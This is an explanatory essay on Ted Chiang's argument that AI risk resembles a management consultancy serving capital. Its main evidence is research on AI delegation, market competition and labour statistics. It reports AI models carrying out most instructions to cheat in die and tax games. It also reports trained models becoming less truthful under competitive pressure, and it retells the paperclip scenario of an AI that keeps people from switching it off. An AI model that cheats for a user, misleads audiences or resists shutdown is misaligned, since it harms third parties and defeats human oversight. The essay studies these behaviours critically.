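# Ted Chiang's essay "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?"

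## The essay, its author and the debate it entered

*Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?* is an essay by the American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang that appeared in The New Yorker on 4 May 2023. Chiang argues that people who worry about artificial intelligence should think of it as a management consultancy, a firm that companies pay for advice on how to run themselves. He thinks AI will do harm mainly by giving its customers what they want, because many of them are companies that want to spend less on workers and escape blame for it. He is unconvinced that an AI would develop goals of its own and stop people from turning it off.

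Chiang, born in 1967, studied computer science at Brown University and worked as a technical writer in the software industry. He has published only about 18 stories in three decades, and they have won four Hugo and four Nebula awards, the main prizes in science fiction. One of them, "Story of Your Life", became the film *Arrival* (2016). Another, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), is about people who raise artificial beings like children. In February 2023 he reached a much wider audience with a New Yorker essay that compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, a compressed copy that has lost detail. The McKinsey essay followed three months later.

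### The fear Chiang wanted to replace

By 2023 some AI researchers and executives were speaking of existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They usually had in mind a runaway AI, which pursues its own goals and which people cannot stop.

Such a machine need not be malicious, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paperclip thought experiment shows. In it, engineers build a machine far more capable than any human and give it one aim, to make as many paperclips as possible. More metal means more paperclips, so the machine's plan will include taking over mines and factories. It can't make paperclips while switched off, so the plan will also include keeping people away from the switch. Carried out in full, the plan turns the whole Earth into paperclips, a result nobody wanted, even though the machine followed its instructions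 throughout.

The story depends on the machine being able to outwit everyone who tries to stop it, and on its makers having failed to include in its aim all the other things they care about. Researchers call work on this second problem alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. Chiang doesn't much like the word. When Julien Crockett raised it with him in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem* (2025), Chiang answered that he was not sure it named anything new. People have long asked what makes a good person and a good society, and he saw no clear difference between those questions and alignment.

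### The argument step by step

The reasoning of the 2023 essay runs roughly as follows.

1. People need metaphors to talk about a new technology, and a bad metaphor will set them worrying about the wrong thing.
2. The usual metaphor for a powerful AI is the genie of the fairy tales. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has used the related story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold. Both comparisons make the danger one of disobedience: the AI does what you told it to do and not what you wanted.
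3. A management consultancy such as McKinsey & Company, which works with ninety per cent of the hundred largest American companies, is a better comparison. A consultancy does what its client pays for, and it lets the client blame someone else for the result. The danger here is obedience to the wrong client.
4. Making AI more obedient would not remove that danger, and most companies would pass over an AI with principles in favour of one that served shareholder value, the worth of the company to its owners.
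5. AI therefore strengthens capital (those who live from owning firms and assets) against labour (those who live from wages), and it will go on doing so unless the people who build it, and the society around them, change course.

Chiang disagrees with Russell about what the Midas story means. He reads it as a story about greed, and says anyone who concludes that Midas should have phrased his wish more carefully has "missed the point". This is good literary criticism but a weak reply to Russell, because Midas was greedy and also worded his wish badly, and the story can carry both morals. A new metaphor can draw attention to an overlooked danger, but it cannot show that the old danger is unreal. Chiang needs a separate reason to doubt runaway AI, and he had offered one two years earlier.

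The word "capitalism" is central to the essay, and Chiang uses it in a narrow sense. According to an account on the broadcasting-industry site NAB Amplify, he means "the ever-growing concentration of wealth among an ever-smaller number of people". He leaves open whether this is inherent to capitalism and says only that it marks capitalism as people practise it today. This definition makes his case easier to accept, since a reader can favour markets and private property and still share the complaint. It also makes the case easier to check, because one can look at who ends up with the money.

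He then uses that sense to reinterpret the paperclip story. He expects a doomsday in which companies, helped by AI, ruin the environment and the working class for shareholder value. Capitalism, he writes, is the machine that will do anything to keep people from switching it off, and its best weapon has been to stop them from thinking about alternatives.

Chiang ends by arguing that if AI is as powerful as its promoters claim, technologists ought to be able to find uses for it other than making capital more ruthless. Their hardest task, and the one they most want to avoid, is to question the belief that more technology is always better and that things will sort themselves out if they carry on as before. He wants the people who build these systems to examine their own part in the world's injustices, and he thinks the outcome depends on whether they do. The writer at NAB Amplify found this the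 truly frightening part, since it leaves everyone relying on people like Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk to put something ahead of profit. But if most companies will choose the AI that makes them the most money, as Chiang says, an engineer who resigns on grounds of conscience can expect to be replaced. Chiang also calls for society to tackle inequality and tame capitalism, which would affect the companies as well as their staff.

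### How the idea developed

Chiang wrote about this idea before ChatGPT existed. In his 2000 story "Seventy-Two Letters", a craftsman tells an inventor of labour-saving robots that social ills have simpler cures, such as shorter hours and better conditions. Delia Cai read the passage to Chiang when she interviewed him about the McKinsey essay for Vanity Fair.

He first applied it to fears of AI in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), an essay for BuzzFeed. His target was Musk, who had told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation. Musk's example, a version of the paperclip story, was an AI built to pick strawberries. As it redesigns itself to pick more of them, it might cover the Earth with strawberry fields, and humanity would die out as a side effect.

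Chiang wanted to know why so many technologists took this seriously. His answer, extracted in New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022), was that they already knew organisations that behave this way. Start-ups aim to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors until they have a monopoly. Chiang had thought it odd that a machine clever enough to solve any problem could not step back and ask whether its plan was a good idea, until he realised that corporations do not do this either. The people in charge of them are presumably capable of it, but the market does not reward them for it. He wrote that he was far more concerned about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about a superintelligence "waking up". Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) recounts his hope that companies would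 wake up instead, by recognising the consequences of their behaviour.

The BuzzFeed essay thus supplied the comparison between companies and runaway machines, and a psychological explanation of the fear, that billionaires expect a superintelligence to behave as they did to get rich. Explaining why people hold a belief does not show whether it is true, however. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander soon objected, in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), that a likeness between companies and such machines does not show that the machines will never exist.

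Chiang put the idea most memorably on 30 March 2021, on the journalist Ezra Klein's podcast. Klein said that many technologists and philosophers fear a superintelligent AI that kills everyone, and asked what that fear reflects. Chiang replied that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", and that the same goes for most fears of technology. In the longer transcript in *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*, he also asked how much a new technology would frighten people if the whole world ran on Scandinavian lines, with health care and child care for everyone and perhaps a basic income. His answer was "much, much less". He claimed that people in such a world could judge a technology on its merits, not that every technology would be harmless.

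This was new because it put the claim in a form that people can argue with. One can imagine the same technology in a different economy and ask which fears would go away. The fear of losing one's job largely would. The fear Klein had asked about would not obviously go away, since a runaway AI would be just as dangerous to people with social benefits such as free child care.

Chiang gave another answer to that fear in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, which The New Yorker published the same week. The essay is about the "intelligence explosion", an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

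The Mac Observer's *The Singularity* notes that Chiang likened this to the ontological argument, which tries to prove that God exists from the definition of God. He asked how far anyone can improve a system for every possible situation at once, including situations it has never encountered. Some improvement seemed possible to him, but an explosion requires practically unlimited improvement. He accepted that improvements can lead to further improvements, but held that this happens in human civilisation as a whole, not inside a single mind. The science-fiction writer Jetse de Vries, replying in *Until Its Time Comes*, agreed with that point and most of the rest, but thought that one simple assumption of Chiang's undermined the whole essay.

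Chiang leaves open the possibility that machines could think. He told Klein, in passages reprinted in New Savanna's *Ted Chiang's interesting thoughts about AI* (2021), that no physical law prevents a machine from being a moral agent. He expected software to progress slowly, from something like an amoeba to an ant, a mouse, a dog and a chimpanzee, and he thought it far more likely that people would mistreat such creatures along the way than that the creatures would suddenly overtake them. His doubts about the speed and route of A.I. progress carry over into the McKinsey essay. If they are wrong, what he says about companies may still hold, but the comparison to a consultancy no longer adequately describes the whole risk.

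### Spring 2023

The essay came out during a period of public alarm about AI. On 29 March 2023, Fortune reported that more than 1,100 people had signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a six-month halt to the development of more powerful systems. The signatories included Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the heads of two AI companies, and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. They pointed out that society had paused other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects and could do so again.

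News broke on 1 May that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of today's AI, had left Google. Prakash (2023) reported in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* that Hinton regretted his life's work because it is hard to stop "bad actors" from using it for bad things. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported that he also thought scientists should make sure they can control AI before expanding it further. His concern about control fits the metaphor of AI as a genie. His concern about bad actors is closer to Chiang's view that the problem is AI's users, although the users Chiang has in mind are respectable companies going about their ordinary business.

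The following day, 2 May, Hollywood's film and television writers went on strike. Pay was the main issue, but their union also wanted limits on the studios' use of AI to write scripts. When Chiang's essay appeared two days later, workers and employers were already in the kind of dispute he describes, partly over AI.

### Reception

Technology bloggers praised the essay at once. By 5 May, Mason (2023) had quoted its passage on blame under the words "Great stuff", in a post also titled *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?*. *Artificial Intelligence McKinsey*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, called the whole piece "terrific" and singled out a paragraph in which Chiang defends the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s.

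The security expert Bruce Schneier (2023), in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI*, called the essay "excellent" on 12 May. Some commenters were less impressed, including one who complained that Chiang makes few points for so many words, "none of them actionable", and writes as though nobody could be both a worker and a shareholder.

Schneier admired Chiang's essay, but at the end of May 2023 he also signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, which began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". He explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not expect AI to cause extinction. He had understood the statement to put AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, as a risk to take seriously without panic.

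Chiang gave a reason why the image of A.I. as a genie is so hard to dislodge. "By personifying things, it's easy to tell a dramatic story," he told Cai (2023), in *We Have Built a Giant Treadmill That We Can't Get Off*. What people call AI seemed to him more like a system, and stories about systems that crush people are less gripping. He also compared the economy to a treadmill. He thought people could probably get off it, but they would first have to agree that they wanted to. Here he spread responsibility much more widely than in the closing pages of the essay, where he placed it mostly on technologists.

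In its 9 October issue, TIME (2023) placed Chiang among the "Innovators" on its list of the hundred most influential people in AI. The profile describes him as one of the sharpest critics of AI and of the corporations behind it. It summarises the McKinsey essay as a warning that, without structural economic change, AI threatens to worsen inequality, weaken workers and strengthen a "tech oligarchy". The summary does not mention the consultancy, although much of the rest of the profile is about metaphors. Chiang objects to the word "hallucination" for a chatbot's false statements because it suggests a mind with sensory experiences. He prefers "confabulation", which is what people do when they unknowingly fill a gap in their memory. His view of runaway AI had not changed. He called a computer that makes itself superintelligent "a really interesting story idea", but found it "just jarring" to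 hear people talk as if it were going to happen.

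## Why an obedient AI could still do harm

Chiang's comparison between AI and a consultancy contains three claims. Managers can use either one to deny responsibility for a decision, either can do great harm by giving clients exactly what they want, and a supplier with principles will lose business to one without them. Some of these claims have much stronger evidence than others.

### Blame

In a passage that NAB Amplify quotes, Chiang writes that companies already use AI to evade responsibility by claiming they are only following "the algorithm", even though they commissioned it.

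Chiang also asks how to keep AI from working as "capital's willing executioners", in an extract that Schneier reproduced. The phrase comes from the full title of Current Affairs' *McKinsey & Company* (2019), an anonymous article by a former McKinsey consultant. It plays on *Hitler's Willing Executioners*, Daniel Goldhagen's 1996 book about the ordinary Germans who carried out the Holocaust. Garrison Lovely probably wrote the article, because Lovely spoke to Jacobin as a former McKinsey employee in *McKinsey Is Ultraprestigious. It's Also a Blight on the World* (2023), an interview that opens with the anonymous piece.

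The former consultant thought that both executives and consultants could avoid blame. Outsiders with data give executives cover for things they might not otherwise have done. The consultants never make the final decision, so they share in a client's successes and escape its failures. When junior staff objected to helping a federal agency that had changed direction under Donald Trump, a senior colleague told them that the firm "does execution, not policy". Slide decks carried the client's logo and rarely McKinsey's name, so a leaked deck would not lead back to the firm.

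McKinsey's work for Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, shows how far this protection extends. According to the Justice Department, Purdue hired the firm for 75 projects in the United States between 2004 and 2019. A Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty in 2007 to marketing the drug as less addictive than other painkillers. In 2010 Purdue introduced a version that was harder to abuse, and sales began to fall. Purdue attributed the decline largely to fewer prescriptions for people who were abusing the drug and to tighter safeguards.

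In 2013 Purdue Pharma asked McKinsey how to raise OxyContin revenue quickly. McKinsey advised it to "turbocharge" sales by concentrating on the heaviest prescribers, including some who wrote unsafe and medically unnecessary prescriptions. A consultant who went out with Purdue's sales staff noted that one pharmacist had a gun and was shaking. The plan slowed the fall in sales, as Purdue had wanted.

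In December 2024 McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million. Prosecutors charged its American subsidiary with conspiring to help Purdue misbrand the drug and with destroying records, but deferred the case for five years, so the firm avoids a trial if it keeps to agreed terms. These include a stricter compliance programme and a ban on marketing work for controlled substances (McKinsey, 2024). The sum includes a penalty of $231 million, a civil settlement of $323 million over false claims on public health programmes, and the $93 million that Purdue had paid in fees. Martin Elling, a former senior partner, agreed to plead guilty to destroying records. The firm apologised and said it should not have taken on the work (Claims Journal, *Consulting Firm McKinsey to Pay $650M to Resolve Criminal Opioid Probe*, 2024).

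This was the first time American prosecutors had held a management consultancy criminally responsible for advice that led a client to commit a crime. McKinsey paid about seven times its fees, though only eleven years after the 2013 project. The case is therefore weak support for the idea that consultants help people avoid blame. Purdue's owners also didn't need much cover, since they gave the plan what one McKinsey partner called "a ringing endorsement". The case supports Chiang's point about obedience much better, because McKinsey did what its client asked, did it well, and other people suffered as a result.

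Experiments give more direct evidence on whether people behave worse when a machine acts for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 such experiments. In several, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one US cent for every point they reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw.

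Of the people who reported the die rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. Others handed the reporting to a simple program, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. When they had to write a rule for each number on the die, about 75 per cent were honest. When they picked sample reports for the program to learn from, about half were. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent were. The results were similar in a group of 597 people and in another of 801 who could choose whether to delegate.

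Köbis and his co-authors explain this by saying that cheating feels less wrong when people can get a machine to cheat without telling it to. Turning a dial towards profit feels less like lying than writing "if the die shows 2, report 6". The study counted any setting short of full accuracy as cheating, but some participants may not have thought a middling setting was dishonest. Even so, the drop in honesty is very large, and "maximise profit" is much closer than a list of rules to what an executive would ask of an AI.

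The comparison with human helpers gives Chiang's argument less support. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. In a second game, about declaring income for tax, they asked machines to declare 82.9 per cent of the income and humans slightly more, 85.0 per cent. Vague instructions seem to matter more than whether the helper is a machine.

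The participants also had only pennies at stake, and nobody was going to hold them to account. The experiments show people easing their own consciences, whereas a company that blames its algorithm has to convince customers, courts and newspapers. Delegation also doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found that it encouraged cooperation in a game where players give up some of their own money to avert a loss to the whole group.

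Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter, replied to Chiang in May 2023 that handing a decision to an AI can increase the blame for it. People can ask for an algorithm's reasons and examine them, while a manager can often act on a hunch without explaining it. On this view, a company that relies on AI loses some freedom because its decisions have to make sense to outsiders. Mowshowitz accepted that "the algorithm said so" sometimes works as an excuse, but added that simple arithmetic and rules of thumb do too.

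There is a good case that delegating to machines can make wrongdoing easier to detect. The economists Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, point out that bias is easier to establish in algorithms than it was in individual loan officers. An investigator can feed a lending program thousands of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the answers, but can't do that with a loan officer. Köbis and his co-authors also acknowledge that people who delegate to machines may leave more evidence behind.

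All this depends on outsiders being able to see the evidence. Elling removed Purdue files from his laptop, and investigators learned of it only because they could examine the machine. If a company can delete its AI's records or keep them to itself, the algorithm is still a good excuse. Chiang is therefore right about many of the companies that don't have to keep such records and show them to a regulator, while Mowshowitz is right about those that do.

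### Obedience

Chiang says that an entirely obedient AI, one that repeatedly checks that it has not misread its instructions, could still easily do as much harm as McKinsey has. People who picture AI as a genie worry that it will misunderstand them, but in Chiang's example the harm requires no misunderstanding.

An obedient AI takes on its user's aims, and those aims may ignore everyone else's interests. The AI will then ignore them too, and understanding the user better will only make it pursue those aims more thoroughly. Obedience alone is therefore not enough to make AI safe for the people around its user. This does not mean that obedient AI is harmful in general, since it would serve a good hospital as faithfully as a bad drug company.

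Korinek and Balwit drew the same distinction a year before Chiang's essay. They call an AI directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever the effect on others, and socially aligned if its goals fit those of society, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects. In their example, a man called Mark builds a system to keep people engaged on a social network and finds that it also polarises them politically. If this dismays him, the system isn't even directly aligned, because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he doesn't mind and leaves it running, it is directly aligned but not socially aligned.

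In an example with invented numbers, a chemical firm in a country with loose pollution rules asks an obedient AI for the most profitable way to get rid of its waste. The AI finds two plans.

| Invented figures, in $ million | Gain to the firm | Cost to outsiders | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: pour the waste into a river | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Plan B: treat most of it first | 6 | 1 | +5 |

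The AI understands the question and answers it correctly by recommending plan A, but people downstream lose more than the firm gains. Economists call their loss an externality, a cost that falls on people who neither agreed to it nor received compensation.

Now suppose the firm has to pay for all the damage it does. Plan A would lose $5 million and plan B would earn $5 million, so the same AI, just as obedient, would recommend plan B. If the firm expects to pay only with probability *p*, plan A is worth 10 − 15*p* million dollars and plan B is worth 6 − *p* million. Plan A stays more attractive as long as *p* is below 4/14, or about 29 per cent. A clever AI can do this calculation, which makes weak enforcement more dangerous than it was when firms only guessed at their chances of getting caught.

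The harder problem is that society often does not agree on what it wants. Korinek and Balwit cite the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved in 1950 that no method of combining people's preferences into a consistent ranking of all options can meet a few modest conditions, unless one person dictates the result. They therefore set a lower standard, under which an AI is socially aligned if it respects the choices people generally agree on, such as saving lives, and is free in other matters. For example, a company may use AI to take customers from a rival, because society accepts competition within the rules even though the rival suffers.

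Almost everyone would agree with Chiang that an AI should not help a company sell opioids to people who are abusing them. People disagree about how to divide income between owners and workers, which is the issue he cares about most. Engineers cannot settle that question by aligning an AI with society, because society has not settled it. Korinek and Balwit would leave it to politics, and suggest that governments could tax excessive automation and give the money to the workers who lose their jobs.

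An obedient AI also makes Chiang's worry more serious because, unlike a consultant, it does not refuse work. The former McKinsey employee wrote that staff who did not want to work for a tobacco company did not have to, although a partner who could find enough willing people would still take the job. A partner who uses an obedient AI no longer needs willing staff to do the work.

Köbis and his co-authors measured this difference by recruiting 975 people to carry out other people's instructions in the die game and paying them to comply. Across the die and tax games, people carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully. AI models carried out about 95 per cent in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game, where the tax went to the Red Cross. A general reminder about honesty often failed to stop them. Adding a flat ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions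 worked best, but someone has to write such a ban for each task. The models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

Mowshowitz, who rejects most of Chiang's essay, shares some of this concern. Companies that depend on people have to keep up morale and attract good staff, which pushes them to treat people well. He expects that pressure to weaken as AI takes over the work.

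### Competition

Chiang argues that building an AI that refuses to help with harmful plans wouldn't solve the problem, because he expects the largest companies to choose an AI that does more for shareholder value. He compares this remedy to fighting McKinsey by opening a consultancy that gives only socially beneficial advice. The largest companies would keep hiring McKinsey for the same reason.

This rests on several assumptions, each of which is sometimes true: buyers care about profit above all and can tell which AI will earn them more, principles cost money, the law allows the harmful product to be sold, and customers, staff and investors will not punish a company for using it.

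The evidence about buyers mostly supports Chiang. Köbis and his co-authors let people choose a helper for the die game after seeing how each candidate had reported earlier rolls. People preferred dishonest helpers, and they were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. The 2022 paper on delegation describes an older experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people sharing out money through another person tended to pick whoever would give the least away.

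His assumption about the law is weaker. McKinsey's agreement with prosecutors bars it for five years from helping anyone market controlled substances. A drug company can still try another consultancy, so a settlement with one firm may only move the work elsewhere. But a rule that binds every supplier removes the advantage of having no principles. Korinek and Balwit propose such rules for AI systems themselves, in addition to rules for the companies that run them. Chiang is right that someone can always build a ruthless AI, but whether a large company dares to buy it depends on the penalty.

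Reputation has been a poor check on McKinsey. By early 2019 the firm had agreed to repay $74 million in fees from a South African power company after an illegal contract there caused a scandal. Four years later, when Chiang wrote his essay, the great majority of the largest American companies were still its clients.

Two Stanford researchers, El and Zou (2025), came closest to a laboratory test of competition in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Another AI model played an audience of twenty characters, who compared two versions and chose one. The researchers then trained each model on the winning versions and, in a second method, also on the reasons the characters gave. They told the models to stay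 truthful throughout.

The paper's summary puts some figures from different models or training methods side by side, so each comparison here keeps to one model and one training method. After training with the second method, Llama won 55.9 per cent of sales contests against its untrained version, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent. In the election task, it won 54.9 per cent of contests, and the share of its messages containing disinformation rose from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent. The biggest change was in Qwen's social media posts. The trained model won 57.5 per cent of contests, and the share of its posts containing disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. One trained model changed the death toll in a report of a bombing from 78 to 80. Another gave a watch a silicone case, though the product description didn't mention silicone.

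Most of these rates are still low, and in one case the rate fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent, as Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more truthful. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's pitches were misleading 1.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.9, but its sales barely changed. El and Zou also showed 925 pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 56.2 per cent of cases. This confirms that the training made the descriptions more persuasive, but not that the false statements were the reason.

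The experiment supports Chiang's view that competition can make AI less honest even when nobody wants it to. However, El and Zou tested a market with no legal or reputational defences against fraud, since a simulated customer can't return the watch case, warn a friend or sue. Their result also doesn't fit well with Chiang's emphasis on obedience. They told the models to be truthful, but market pressure made the models less so, which is the kind of disobedience that Chiang thinks people worry about too much.

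In 2026, a real buyer and seller clashed over an AI's principles. Anthropic had sold its Claude models for national security work under contracts that ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. In March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and his department ordered its removal within 180 days.

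Anthropic sued. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon, finding that the department had "ample support" for its decision. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with a California court's decision on a parallel designation (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that a rehearing was likely, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the government in three major cases since 2018.

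This case only partly fits Chiang's prediction. A large customer did reject an AI because of its maker's principles, but that customer, the Pentagon, does not seek profit and has no shareholders. It wanted to decide for itself how to use a tool it had bought, and it could do far more than switch suppliers, because its order also affected its contractors. There is also a respectable argument for its position. Korinek and Balwit warn that a supposed altruist who misjudges what society wants becomes a dictator. Many people would also rather have an elected government than a private company decide what the army may do.

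Anthropic's commercial record is some evidence against Chiang's argument. The company has become one of the leading AI developers largely by selling to businesses, while limiting what customers may do with its models. Even the Pentagon used Claude under the two restrictions before demanding their removal. But a bank or a retailer loses nothing by agreeing not to build autonomous weapons. A harder test would be a limit that cost ordinary business customers money, such as a refusal to help a drug company find the doctors who prescribe its drugs most.

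## Jobs, wages and wealth

Chiang expects workers to suffer if companies choose the AI that is most profitable for them. In a passage reproduced in kottke.org's *Imagining an Alternative to AI-Supercharged Capitalism*, he writes that McKinsey and similar firms "helped normalize the practice of mass layoffs" as a way to raise share prices and executives' pay, and so helped destroy the American middle class. AI may now give managers a cheap replacement for human workers.

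Chiang argues that progress has to include better lives for people who work, and that greater efficiency is pointless if the savings go only into shareholders' bank accounts. His argument therefore depends on where the savings go. A company that makes the same goods with fewer people can keep the savings as profit, but it can also raise the pay of the remaining staff or cut its prices, and competitors may force it to do so.

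### What the Luddites wanted

Chiang writes that "we should all strive to be Luddites." By his account, the textile workers who broke machines were angry that their wages were falling while food prices and factory owners' profits rose. They also objected to child labour, unsafe conditions and shoddy goods. If an owner paid his workers well, they left his machines alone. Chiang blames "a smear campaign by the forces of capital" for turning "Luddite" into an insult. He suggests that when someone is called a Luddite, people should ask whether the accuser wants to improve lives or just to accumulate capital.

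Others support much of this history. The journalist Brian Merchant, interviewed in Scientific American's *What the Luddites Can Teach Us about AI*, called the idea that the Luddites simply hated technology "not accurate". An article from RIT describes how the cloth workers protested and lobbied Parliament before they began breaking machines. The novelist Cory Doctorow made Chiang's point sixteen months earlier, in *Science Fiction is a Luddite Literature* (2022). He wrote that the factory owners chose to employ fewer people for the same long hours at lower pay, and that a Martian watching through a telescope could not have explained why the gains from the machines should go to the owners.

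The blogger segyges takes a much less friendly view of the Luddites, based on Karl Marx. Marx wrote that early workers smashed machinery when they should have attacked the economic system, and that they hoped to restore "the vanished status of the workman of the Middle Ages". On this reading, the Luddites were defending the privileges of a craft. That is compatible with Chiang's account, since skilled workers can demand fair pay and also want to keep out cheaper competitors. But it makes the Luddites a less obvious model for people who want economic justice for everyone.

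### Consultants and their clients' workers

Consultancies rarely reveal their clients, so it is hard to check how they affect workers. Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer (2025) addressed this problem in *What Does Consulting Do?* by using Belgian tax records, which show which companies paid the ten largest strategy consultancies between 2002 and 2023. They found 313 companies whose spending on these firms suddenly reached at least €50,000 and at least three times its average over the previous three years. They could follow 296 of them from four years before the jump to four years after it. The average client spent about €600,000 in the first year, or 3 per cent of its wage bill.

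The three economists estimated what would have happened without the consultants by building a comparison group from companies that never hired them. They weighted these companies so that the group's trends matched those of the clients before the consultants arrived. The table gives the differences between the two groups afterwards.

| Outcome for clients, compared with similar companies | Average change, from the year of hiring to four years later |
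|---|---|
| Value added per worker | +3.6% |
| Average wage | +2.7% |
| Number of employees | about −2.5%, but could be chance |
| Revenue | about +1%, but could be chance |
| Dismissals | small rise |
| Profit margin | no clear change |
| Workers' share of the value added | no clear change |

These results count against Chiang's premise. Labour productivity rose slightly at client firms, and higher wages may have absorbed most of the gain. The Belgian data did not support the idea that consultants shift income away from workers or between managers and owners. Bijnens and colleagues had asked 70 academics for their views before reporting the results, and 45 per cent supported that idea.

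The study acknowledges several weaknesses. Companies decide for themselves when to hire consultants, so some of the changes might have happened without them. Average wages also rise when a company dismisses its lowest-paid staff, even if nobody gets a raise. And Belgian executives usually bill their employers through their own companies, so the wage figures would not show a jump in executive pay, which is part of Chiang's complaint.

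More importantly, the study does not test Chiang's claim that consultancies made mass layoffs *normal*. If they did, companies that never hired a consultant would have copied the practice too, and a comparison between clients and non-clients would not capture that effect. Belgium is also a poor stand-in for the United States, because collective agreements cover almost all Belgian workers and make it harder for owners to keep all the gains. The study is still good evidence that hiring consultants does not usually make a client's workers poorer, at least in a country like Belgium.

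### The workers' share

American workers received 52.9 per cent of the country's output as pay and benefits in the second quarter of 2026, GDN Online reported from official figures. This labour share was down from 53.7 per cent in the first quarter and was the lowest since the series began in 1947. It had already reached a record low of 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

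This is the direction Chiang predicted, but the fall began decades before ChatGPT, and GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) adds that workers have lost bargaining power since the pandemic, when employers briefly struggled to find staff. AI may also be contributing. In the second quarter output rose 1.7 per cent while hours worked rose only 0.3 per cent, and Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) gives early effects of AI as one possible reason for the gap, along with other efficiency gains and a better allocation of workers.

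Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls, if output rises faster. A falling labour share is also only indirect evidence that wealth is being concentrated among fewer and fewer people, which is what worries Chiang most, because labour income includes chief executives' salaries and capital income includes the dividends in nurses' pension funds.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put the total for November 2026 at 75,321, 71 per cent more than in October and the highest for any November since 2022.

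Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of these November cuts, or 28 per cent, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. From January to November they blamed it for 142,393 cuts, 21 per cent of the total and 160 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. But the monthly count varies widely, and was only about 1,300 in October.

Total layoffs, by contrast, fell 41 per cent in the first eleven months of the year, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), which puts the unemployment rate at 4.1 per cent in October. Together, these figures imply that the cuts blamed on AI rose by nearly 90,000 while all other cuts roughly halved, from about 1.1 million to a little over half a million. If the other cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share would have been about 12 per cent instead of 21.

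There is also reason to doubt employers who attribute layoffs to AI. A manager who hired too many people or lost customers would much rather tell investors that the company is modernising. Chiang complains that companies hide behind "the algorithm", and if he is right, their explanations for layoffs are poor evidence for his forecast about jobs. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) raised similar doubts in October, and reported that Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast want employers to name the work that AI will change.

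Some employers do come closer to this. CFi.CN reports that Procter & Gamble plans to use automation to cut its product-supply staff by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. This is more specific than a general reference to AI, but it is a plan for the next four years, not a count of jobs already lost.

### Young workers

Payroll records track employment without relying on what employers say. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which processes wages for other firms. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and compared employment across the groups since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

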